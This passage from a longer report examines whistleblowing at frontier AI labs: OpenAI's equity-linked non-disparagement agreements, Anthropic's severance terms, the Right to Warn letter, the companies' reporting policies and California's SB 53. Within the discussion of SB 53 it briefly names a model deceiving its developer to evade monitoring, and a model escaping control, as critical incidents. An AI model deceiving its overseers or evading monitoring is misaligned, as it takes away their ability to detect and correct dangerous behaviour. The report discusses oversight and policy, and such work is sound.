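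Piper published a second report on 22 May that included the documents. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, the vice-president of people, had signed a termination letter telling a departing employee to sign a release within sixty days to keep the units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the agreement that contained the non-disparagement clause. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents that gave the company its powers to cancel units and control sales. Kwon told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Lightcap had signed exit papers with the old language as late as 29 April 2024.

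Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that Altman had known after all. His signature doesn't quite prove this, since chief executives sign long documents without reading them closely, and he could have approved a power to cancel equity without knowing how his staff were using it. But the provision was unusual, and it is hard to see why lawyers would have written it into the company's founding papers without discussing it with anyone senior. It would also have been strange for him to believe that nearly everyone who left was choosing freely to stay silent for life.

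Fortune (2025) reported that twelve former OpenAI employees supported part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in a court brief. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Sam Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements. Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and no court has decided whether his claim is true.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). OpenAI said it would also remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kokotajlo therefore kept the equity he had expected to lose. The reversal came six days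 after the first report on the policy, which by Kwon's account had been in place for five years.

### Who was released

The memo released what Bloomberg described as "a majority" of past employees, but not all of them. It made an exception for people with mutual agreements, who had negotiated a promise from OpenAI not to criticise them in return. These people were probably senior, since few junior staff could have obtained such a promise, and senior staff tend to know most about how a company makes decisions. OpenAI has not said how many people the exception covered.

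Releases also differed from person to person. In one email, which a recipient quoted under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". Another email released its recipient from the bans on criticism and on recruiting staff but left the rest of the contract unchanged. OpenAI could later change its intention, and Barnes pointed out that her original agreement required both parties to sign any amendment. A court would probably still hold the company to such an email if somebody had relied on it before speaking, but this was not certain.

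A former employee who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received a release and wanted to say so publicly, but noticed that the secrecy clause still barred him from acknowledging that the obligation had ever existed. He asked OpenAI for permission, and it agreed. He wondered whether others were staying quiet for the same reason.

The *Canaries* post tried to establish who was still bound. It estimated that more than 500 people might have signed over the years, and had found five who had publicly reported being released. Its main concern was former OpenAI staff who had gone on to test or regulate AI, including officials at the British and American AI safety institutes, and it invited everyone on its list to say if they were free. Several did. Evan Hubinger, Krueger and O'Keefe had never been bound, either because they had refused or because OpenAI had not offered them the agreement. This method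 can identify people who are free, but someone who says nothing may be bound, cautious or uninterested, so the low number of replies doesn't show that OpenAI had left hundreds of people bound.

Barnes doubted that the ban on criticism had been the main restraint. She had signed it, and she wrote that the fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, partly because she had assumed the clause did not cover fair and factual criticism. In her experience, confidentiality agreements and the labs' informal power mattered more. A lab can, for instance, become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Many of the people Piper interviewed also said they feared Altman himself more than losing their equity. These other pressures remained after the clauses were removed.

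### Whether the clauses were enforceable

No court is known to have ruled on OpenAI's exit agreements. Barnes wrote that she later received legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

The main argument against the exit agreement comes from ordinary contract law. A promise generally binds someone only if they get something in return, which lawyers call consideration. OpenAI offered departing employees equity units they had already earned, and handing over what is already owed does not normally count as consideration. OpenAI could reply that the joining papers had always made the units conditional on a general release. But those papers mentioned only a release of claims, so a court could well decide that employees had to give up only their right to sue. OpenAI weakened its position further when it declared that nobody's equity had ever been at risk, because if that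 was true, employees who signed had received nothing for their silence.

OpenAI's best defence was probably that its equity units were interests in a partnership. Delaware, whose law governs many American partnerships, gives partners wide freedom to set their own terms. In January 2024 the Delaware Supreme Court held in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* that a partnership could withhold money from former partners who went to work for competitors, because they had agreed to that condition. A company could argue by analogy that a partner may also agree to lose units for refusing to sign a release. But the partners in that case knew the condition in advance, while OpenAI's staff learned what the release contained only when they left. California, where most of them worked, also generally lets employees reject a contract term that puts disputes under another state's law, unless their own lawyer helped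 negotiate it.

Federal labour law was more directly relevant to OpenAI's exit agreements. In February 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled in *McLaren Macomb* on severance agreements that a Michigan hospital had offered to eleven workers it was permanently laying off. The agreements forbade them to disparage the hospital or reveal the terms. The board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering such an agreement, because it deters people from using their right to act together over their working conditions. It objected to the secrecy clause partly because a worker bound by one could not warn colleagues facing the same offer, which was also the situation at OpenAI.

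The decision would have helped only some of OpenAI's staff. The underlying law excludes managers and supervisors, so it probably did not cover Leike or Sutskever. The law protects speech about working conditions, and a warning that a future model might endanger the public isn't obviously speech of that kind. A federal appeals court upheld the order against the hospital in September 2024 but declined to endorse the board's broader reasoning. In February 2025 the agency's new leadership withdrew the guidance telling its staff to apply the decision widely.

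A California statute that took effect in 2022 also limits exit agreements. An employer cannot use one to stop people from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace. The agreement must tell employees that they may consult a lawyer and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have met this minimum, since seven days normally include exactly five business days, but it still gave people very little time. The statute covers only conduct that the employee has reason to believe is illegal, so it does not protect employees who want to discuss lawful dangers.

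The parts of the agreement that forbade criticism were therefore legally weak, and the threat to cancel equity was at least open to challenge. But an employee who contested the terms would have needed to spend years in arbitration against a company worth tens of billions of dollars, with most of their family's wealth at stake. The terms could therefore keep people quiet even if no judge would enforce them. In July 2024 whistleblowers took the matter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares. This gave them a way to challenge the agreements without suing.

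### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic had also used secret non-disparagement agreements. On 30 June 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that he knew from private information that the company had offered at least one employee a large sum to promise never to say anything bad about it or reveal the promise. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied within days and confirmed part of this. Anthropic had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He wrote that even this limited use conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, shortly after the reports about OpenAI. He said that anyone who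 had signed such terms was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

McCandlish regretted that some of the agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that his was clear and explicitly forbade him to discuss its existence, though Anthropic had since released him from it.

Anthropic's practice was much less coercive than OpenAI's. An employee who turned down the severance lost a payment the company had never owed them and kept everything they had earned. But Anthropic's agreements were probably easier to enforce, because severance that a company doesn't already owe is real consideration. The effect on the public was similar, since someone who asked a former Anthropic employee about the company could receive a polite answer without knowing that the employee had accepted money in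 exchange for not criticizing it.

In October 2024 Anthropic committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, that any future non-disparagement clause would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed. The company could still pay for silence on other subjects, such as how it treats its staff or conducts its business. Safety concerns may be hard to separate from these subjects. A complaint that managers ignore bad news, for example, is about both management and safety.

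### Other labs, and the terms that apply now

Piper looked for other companies that threatened vested equity in this way and found only TikTok, according to thezvi. She reported that the other leading AI labs had no similar policy. Her findings covered only equity, and Anthropic's admission six weeks later showed how easily a secret agreement of another kind could escape notice, because people bound by the strictest terms are the least able to tell a journalist about them.

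Some evidence about Google comes from Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind before joining the British government's AI Safety Institute. He wrote in a comment under the *Canaries* post that he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement. Google's parent company had bound him only to a time-limited promise not to recruit its staff, which he called far more normal. One person's terms don't show what everyone at Google signs, and even less is publicly known about exit agreements at xAI.

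Meta has shown that a company can enforce a non-disparagement clause years later. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, signed one in her 2017 severance agreement. When she published a critical memoir in March 2025, Meta went to arbitration and obtained an emergency order barring her from promoting it. The order limited what she could say publicly about the book, though it still became a bestseller and she testified to the Senate in April. Meta's legal position was stronger than OpenAI's would have been, because her case concerned a social media business rather than AI safety and she had accepted severance pay.

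Public knowledge of OpenAI's exit terms still comes mainly from the promises it made in May 2024. In June 2024 it added that current and former employees would face the same limits when they sold equity. CzechCrunch's *Včera ajťáci, dnes mají miliony dolarů na účtech*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, reports that about 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of equity in October 2025, or about $11 million each on average. Former employees' participation makes a general ban on them unlikely, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI turned away any individual critic. OpenAI replaced profit participation units with ordinary restricted stock units in January 2026, according to National Law Review's *Musk v. Altman and the New Economics of AI Executive Compensation* (2026), and Anthropic already used conventional shares and options.

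Former employees still worry about equity they cannot sell. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company and was willing to publicly discuss the weaknesses of the labs' business model. His vested OpenAI equity was locked up, and he said he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it" because it made up a huge proportion of his net worth.

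## The demand for a right to warn, and how companies answered it

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to TIME, eleven of them were current or former OpenAI employees. The other two came from Google DeepMind. Less than two weeks before the letter, OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their promises not to criticise it.

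Seven people signed by name. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had all left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Only Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had worked at Anthropic, signed by name while still employed at a lab. He said at the time that he had nothing to warn about at either company, which made his signature less risky than an accusation would have been. Four of the six anonymous signatories still worked at OpenAI. Nobody from Meta, Microsoft or xAI signed.

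The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than outsiders about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They wrote that staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account until governments supervised them effectively. But broad confidentiality agreements barred staff from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. The prominent AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

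### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. The first, which covers only criticism about risks, says a company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids such criticism, or punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit". OpenAI had held the power to cancel former employees' equity and to bar them from tender offers, and this wording covers both because each hinders an economic benefit.

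Under the second principle, companies would set up a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. This would help people who expect punishment if the company learns their names. "Verifiably" presumably means that employees could check the anonymity, for instance because an outside firm runs the system and they can reach it from a private computer. But if only four people saw a test result, the company could still narrow the source of a report about it to those four, however well the system worked.

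Under the third principle, companies would support open criticism and let current and former staff raise concerns about risk with the public as well as with boards and regulators, as long as trade secrets stay protected. A confidentiality agreement can be so broad that employees cannot tell whether a general remark about safety would breach it, and employees who are unsure will usually say nothing.

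The fourth principle goes further, because it covers confidential information. A company would not retaliate against current or former employees who publicly share such information about risks "after other processes have failed".

### Confidential information as a last resort

The signatories accepted two limits on public disclosure. Staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and once a company had an adequate anonymous process that reached its board, regulators and an independent organisation, staff should try that process first. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public, which gives companies a reason to build the process.

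Suppose an engineer learns that her company has released a model although an internal test showed that it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. She reports this anonymously to the board, which does nothing, and to the independent organisation, which agrees with her but has no power to act. The fourth principle would let her tell a journalist about the test and its result. She should leave out the prompts that produced the dangerous answers, because people can understand the warning without them.

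Companies have serious objections to this. If the engineer is wrong, nobody can take the information back, and an account of how a safeguard failed can show a criminal or a foreign intelligence service how to defeat it. She may not know all the relevant facts. The company has security staff and other researchers who can judge whether a disclosure is dangerous, and she would be overriding their judgment.

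This gets worse as more people have access. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the decision falls to whoever is most convinced, and that person may also be the most mistaken. If 200 employees know something that ought to stay secret, and each independently has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that the public must know it, the chance that at least one of them discloses it is about 87%. The real figure would probably be lower, because colleagues talk to one another and tend to make the same mistakes. But letting any one person publish will still produce more mistaken disclosures than requiring several people to agree.

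OpenAI rejected the fourth principle largely on security grounds. Its *Raising Concerns Policy*, which it made public in October 2024, distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets. The company said that because its technology matters to national security, confidentiality agreements would continue to forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

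This objection is very strong when the information is dangerous in itself, such as model weights or a working method of evading a safeguard. It is much weaker when an employee wants to reveal only that the company skipped a test, which would embarrass the company but give an attacker little. OpenAI's current rules do not separate the two cases. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), in a revision dated 12 January, lists any "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct and expects colleagues to report it.

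A company that controls every disclosure also relies on a single judgement, and its executives may lose money if the warning comes out. One person with a stake in the outcome can then suppress a warning that everyone else thinks the public should hear, which is a counterpart to the unilateralist's curse.

The signatories did not say who decides that the other processes have failed, so an employee could treat any answer she disliked as a failure. One solution would be to let her publish only if the independent organisation agreed that the concern was serious, which would provide a check on her judgment without giving the company a veto.

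OpenAI's staff in the European Union already have something close to the fourth principle. According to the appendix to the 2026 policy, EU law may protect employees who disclose a concern publicly, including to the media, if they have already reported it and nobody took appropriate action in time. It may also protect them if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent, or that going to an authority would expose them to retaliation. The policy offers no equivalent to staff in San Francisco.

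### The complaint to the SEC and the Senate hearing

In July 2024 a group of anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's employment and exit agreements. They relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with the agency's staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A contract's wording can break the rule even if the company never enforces the contract.

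The whistleblowers objected to four features of the agreements. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They had to keep the agreements secret. They also had to give up SEC whistleblower awards, which can reach 30% of the money the agency collects when a person's information leads to a large penalty.

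WhatJobs' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File SEC Complaint Over Safety Risks* repeats press reports in which one of the whistleblowers said the contracts signaled that the company did not want employees talking to federal regulators. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that OpenAI had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The policy was not yet public, so outsiders could not check it. Removing the non-disparagement terms did not address the complaints about prior consent and whistleblower awards.

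The rule applies to private companies. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards. A fine of that size would hardly matter to OpenAI, but in some cases under the rule companies have also had to tell former employees that they are free to talk to the SEC.

As far as is known, the SEC has not announced any penalty against OpenAI. It investigates confidentially and doesn't have to say when it closes a case, so the lack of an announcement doesn't show that it found the agreements lawful. Even a successful complaint would have done little to protect reports of most safety concerns, because the rule covers only reports about possible violations of securities law. A report about a dangerous model would qualify if, for example, the company had misled investors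 about the danger.

On 17 September 2024 four former insiders testified before a Senate subcommittee: Saunders, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed in 2021, and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta. Toner's recommendations to Congress included whistleblower protections. Saunders said that, for long periods while he was at OpenAI, security weaknesses would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. He did not explain how, and senators could understand the problem without details that would help a thief. At least some serious warnings therefore do not require the disclosures that companies fear most.

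### The campaign for published policies

Unless a company publishes its reporting policy, outsiders cannot judge it, and employees who are afraid to ask about it cannot easily do so either. In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit project that supports insiders at AI companies, began a campaign for labs to publish their policies. More than 35 signatories joined, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. *AI Companies*, the launch announcement, called for labs to publish the complete policy, including which people and wrongdoing it covers, how to report, and what protections it offers.

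AIWI sorts companies into levels by how open they are about their whistleblowing policies. A company at Level 0 says it has a policy but does not let the public evaluate it. At Level 1, the full policy is public. At Level 2, the company also publishes evidence of how the system works in practice, such as the number of reports, the number of retaliation complaints, and how satisfied whistleblowers were. When the campaign began, only OpenAI had reached Level 1, and no lab had reached Level 2. Other industries are ahead. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

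The Information reports that one company, which it does not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. This is surprising, because the campaign had requested a document that describes procedures and contains no trade secrets.

Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it the first lab to do so without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. Regulation may have played some part, since a California law requiring large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel took effect two weeks later. But Anthropic had already said in a survey that it expected to share more soon, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

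### What the policies promise

Most of what outsiders know about the unpublished policies comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, sent them a detailed questionnaire and published the replies from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The table combines these replies with the published documents.

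| Company | Is the policy public? | Subjects covered | People covered | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Staff and contractors; former staff where EU law requires it | Yes, with two-way messages |
| Anthropic | Partly | Breaches of its safety framework in the published part; wider safety concerns by its own account | Staff, former staff, contractors and research partners, by its own account | Yes, through an outside platform |
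| Google DeepMind | Only a general code of conduct | Breaches of law and wider safety concerns, by its own account | Staff, former staff, contractors and research partners, by its own account | Yes, with technical safeguards, by its own account |
| xAI | No | Breaches of law only, by its own account | Not public | Yes, but with no technical safeguards specified |

AIWI says Meta has disclosed that it has a policy but has not made it public. Microsoft has a public code of conduct and accepts anonymous reports of legal and ethical breaches, but it wrote these rules for the whole company, not specifically for AI risks. Google told the institute that its policy was public because anyone can read its code of conduct. AIWI disagrees because the code does not include Google's internal policies for handling reports.

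OpenAI has met most of the signatories' demand on non-disparagement agreements. It told the Future of Life Institute that it no longer uses non-disparagement clauses except in mutual agreements. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict public statements, but not reports made internally or to a regulator. Anthropic's October 2024 commitment also protects criticism about safety.

Both companies also let staff report anonymously. OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, two months before the letter. OpenAI says it cannot see data that would identify someone who uses the line, though it can exchange messages with them. Anthropic uses a platform run by an outside company, NAVEX, for reports that it has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two more internal channels: an alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for suggesting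 safety improvements.

The companies have been less willing to let these reports bypass management. At OpenAI, the Compliance team receives them and decides whether a safety concern should go to senior leaders or to the board's safety committee. The 2026 policy gives staff no direct route to that committee, although OpenAI had named board members as possible recipients in its survey answers. At Anthropic, reports that the company has broken its safety policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out that policy. In December 2025 this was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Reports about his own conduct go to the company's president, a close colleague of his. xAI listed its legal department, human resources, managers and outside authorities as recipients, but not its board.

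OpenAI's policy also provides a weaker process for safety concerns than for other complaints. If an employee reports misconduct, meaning a breach of law or company policy or a workplace hazard, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents and interviews people, and the employee should normally hear back within thirty days. If the employee instead reports an AI safety concern, such as weak safeguards against a known misuse, Compliance consults experts on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. The review could end with a finding that the right executives knew of the danger and went ahead, without anyone judging whether they should have.

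These categories can be hard to tell apart. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its safety framework as an AI safety concern, but counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who wants a real investigation may therefore have to claim that a colleague broke the rules on purpose, which is harder to prove and more likely to make enemies.

OpenAI covers former staff especially poorly, even though they made up most of the letter's named signatories. Its main policy applies to people who currently provide services to the company, and mentions former employees only in the EU appendix. OpenAI told the institute that people who have left can still use some of its channels. But it did not include them among the people its policy protects from retaliation, and a company can still retaliate against former employees while they hold equity they cannot sell. Anthropic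 and Google DeepMind said their policies protect former employees, suppliers and anyone who helps a whistleblower.

xAI described the narrowest policy of the four. The institute listed seven forms of retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and legal action, and xAI answered that its policy explicitly prohibits none of them.

The companies' answers about disclosures to outsiders are the least reliable. The institute asked whether policies protect staff who disclose a serious concern to external parties, such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose the most generous option, full protection. But OpenAI mentioned only government agencies in a note to its answer, and its published policy protects disclosures to the media only under EU law. Google DeepMind's answer may overstate its protection just as much, but outsiders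 can't compare it with the full policy.

OpenAI staff now have a clear right to approach the authorities. Under the company's policy, they can do so without telling the company beforehand, and the SEC, Congress and the California attorney general's hotline are among the contacts it lists. This reverses the requirement to get the company's consent first, which the whistleblowers complained about in 2024.

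### How outsiders grade the policies

AIWI has examined OpenAI's policy more closely than any other. It compared the original three-page version of 2024 with the EU's whistleblowing directive and the best-practice principles of Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. Legal scholars and practitioners contributed to the review, and AIWI sent its findings to OpenAI. AIWI judges in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the revised version wholly or partly meets eight of thirteen recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived, so it is unclear how much AIWI influenced the changes.

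The total of eight includes partial improvements. AIWI also praises the new deadlines without mentioning that OpenAI set them for misconduct reports, not safety concerns. Still, AIWI calls the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier lab has published.

Several of AIWI's criticisms remain. OpenAI does not explain how independent the Compliance team is from its lawyers and executives, or report how well the system works. It also offers no appeal to an employee who disagrees with the outcome. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticized the earlier policy for sending reports through the legal team, whose job is to defend the company. Giving Compliance the central role reduces that conflict of interest but does not remove it if the team answers to the same executives.

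AIWI cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three. The evaluation covered Google as a whole, so it is only indirect evidence about Google DeepMind.

In December 2025 SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, graded the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on each criterion would score 54%.

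These scores cover risk management in general, but some of the weaknesses affect anyone who reports a concern. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic described in detail something like a dedicated executive risk officer, and the median score for this was zero. Without internal auditors or a risk officer, an employee's complaint is likely to go to managers who have a commercial reason to reject it.

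### Whether staff use the channels

No major lab publishes figures on how many concerns its staff report or what happens to those concerns. AIWI says Anthropic once informally gave METR some information on the use of its reporting system during a review of its safety policy. Anthropic has since promised to monitor compliance with its reporting policy, including through external reviews, but has not committed to publishing the results.

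Without figures, it is hard to tell whether anyone trusts these channels. Even with figures, a low number of reports could mean either that little goes wrong or that people are afraid. In a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American public companies, companies with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer material lawsuits. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that frequent reporting can be a sign of a healthy company.

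AIWI interviewed current and former lab insiders and found that a large share, for which it gives no figure, did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One wrote in its survey that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for making a report rather than open punishment. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken training on how to report. People who answer a whistleblower organisation's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, even a well-written policy would not reassure employees who think that reading it will attract attention.

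A promise not to retaliate may also be unenforceable. Most American technology staff work at will, so their employer can dismiss them for almost any lawful reason. AIWI warns that an internal policy usually creates no legal right unless its text grants one. An employee who relies on the policy and then loses her job may have no claim unless a statute protects her.

Reporting internally can itself be risky. AIWI cites figures from the SEC's whistleblower programme showing that 75% of successful whistleblowers in 2021 had reported internally first, and that about 95% of documented retaliation cases involved people who had done so. The 75% covers only successful cases, so the two figures can't show how much more often people who report internally suffer retaliation. But some difference is to be expected, since an employer cannot punish a report it does not know about.

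The case of Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, shows how an internal report can stall even at a company with well-established channels. In December 2023 he told Microsoft he had found a way round the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind its image generator. The company referred him to OpenAI. When he heard nothing, he posted an open letter online, and by his account Microsoft's legal department told him to delete it. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission. Microsoft said it had robust internal channels for such concerns, and that the technique he reported did not bypass its safety filters. Jones kept his job, but he evidently did not think the internal process had dealt with his concern.

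Trust also depends on what employees see happen to colleagues who speak to outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over what it called mishandled information. The researchers warned of a chilling effect on their former colleagues, according to KJZZ. Karl Koch, who co-leads AIWI, and two co-authors argued that a lab under a voluntary system will share only what it wants to (Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*).

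### Help from outside the labs

The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. This suits someone reporting fraud, which a regulator can act on. It is less useful to an engineer who wants to stop a launch next week, since her manager may be the only person who can do so in time. AIWI is more cautious and recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious.

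Several organisations help insiders do this. AIWI connects them with specialised non-profits and pro bono lawyers, and offers grants towards their defence. Psst.org, another non-profit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry.

AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service for people who are unsure whether they have found a real problem. An insider can anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information, and she and AIWI choose the experts together. This could spare the insider and her company a mistaken disclosure. But the experts don't see the evidence, so they can often say only whether the problem would be serious if her description is right.

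## What whistleblower law protects

In December 2026, a lab employee's legal protection for reporting a danger depended mainly on where she worked, what her job was and whether the company had broken a law. California had a statute written for frontier labs, and the European Union protected people who reported breaches of its AI Act. Congress had not passed an equivalent.

### California's SB 53

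The governor signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. Most of the law concerns transparency, requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. A separate chapter covers whistleblowers.

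That chapter applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Some duties apply only to large developers, meaning companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are well above that figure.

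Within those companies, the chapter protects only "covered employees", meaning those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a theft of model weights that causes harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe her information shows either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the law's transparency rules. She is protected even if that reasonable belief turns out to be wrong.

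The California Legislature defined catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. If a chatbot drove a hundred users into mental health crises one at a time, the danger an employee reported would probably fall outside this definition, because the harm didn't come from a single incident.

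A covered employee may report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix it. The company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop her. The law does not list journalists or outside evaluators among the recipients. The attorney general may share a report with other parts of government after considering trade secrets and security, but the public cannot obtain it through a records request.

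Large developers must also run an internal channel that covered employees can use anonymously. To use it, an employee needs only a good-faith belief, a lower bar than reasonable cause. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though it need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This process is firmer than the one in OpenAI's published policy for safety concerns.

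If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. She has to show that her report probably contributed to the company's decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can issue a temporary order, for instance to halt a dismissal, and must consider whether the punishment would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins, the company may also have to pay her lawyers. The chapter sets no figure for damages, but she can still claim them under other laws.

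It is too early to tell how well any of this works. The attorney general's first annual summary of employee reports is due by 1 January 2027.

### The staff SB 53 leaves out

Earlier versions of the bill covered employees in general, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who trains models, a product manager and a security guard may all see something alarming, but none of them is clearly "responsible for" the risk of critical incidents. A company could also argue that a junior researcher only contributes to risk assessments that someone else is responsible for. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) still called the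 law a step forward, because it protects internal reports and requires companies to tell employees their rights.

The legislature did not explain the narrowing in the bill. In its findings, it calls for "targeted interventions" that balance AI's benefits against its risks, and people whose job is to assess a danger are presumably less likely to misjudge it. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, also needed the signature of Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed his more demanding AI safety bill the year before. And the drafters expected other staff to have some protection already, since one clause preserves their right to report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower statute.

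Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code protects employees at almost any company. An employee may tell a government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate if she reasonably believes her information reveals a violation of a law or regulation. The section also protects her if she refuses to take part in a violation. The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53. She can recover lost pay and other damages, and a court can add a penalty of up to $10,000 and her legal fees.

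SB 53 made the general statute much more useful to AI staff by creating rules that a lab can break. Ignoring its own safety policy used to be the standard example of a lab's dangerous but lawful conduct. In California, a large developer that does this now breaks the law, and any of its employees can report it. "Illusion" is therefore too strong a word for most staff's position. But they have no protection when they report a danger that involves no violation, and the company need not give them the anonymous reporting channel or the notice of rights that covered employees receive.

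### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators dropped the whistleblower provisions of an early draft, so staff there will rely on the state's general statute, section 740 of its Labor Law. It goes further than California's by protecting an employee who reasonably believes that a company's practice poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the practice is legal. It also covers former employees and individual contractors. The employee can tell a supervisor or a public body, but must usually try to alert the employer before going to a public body.

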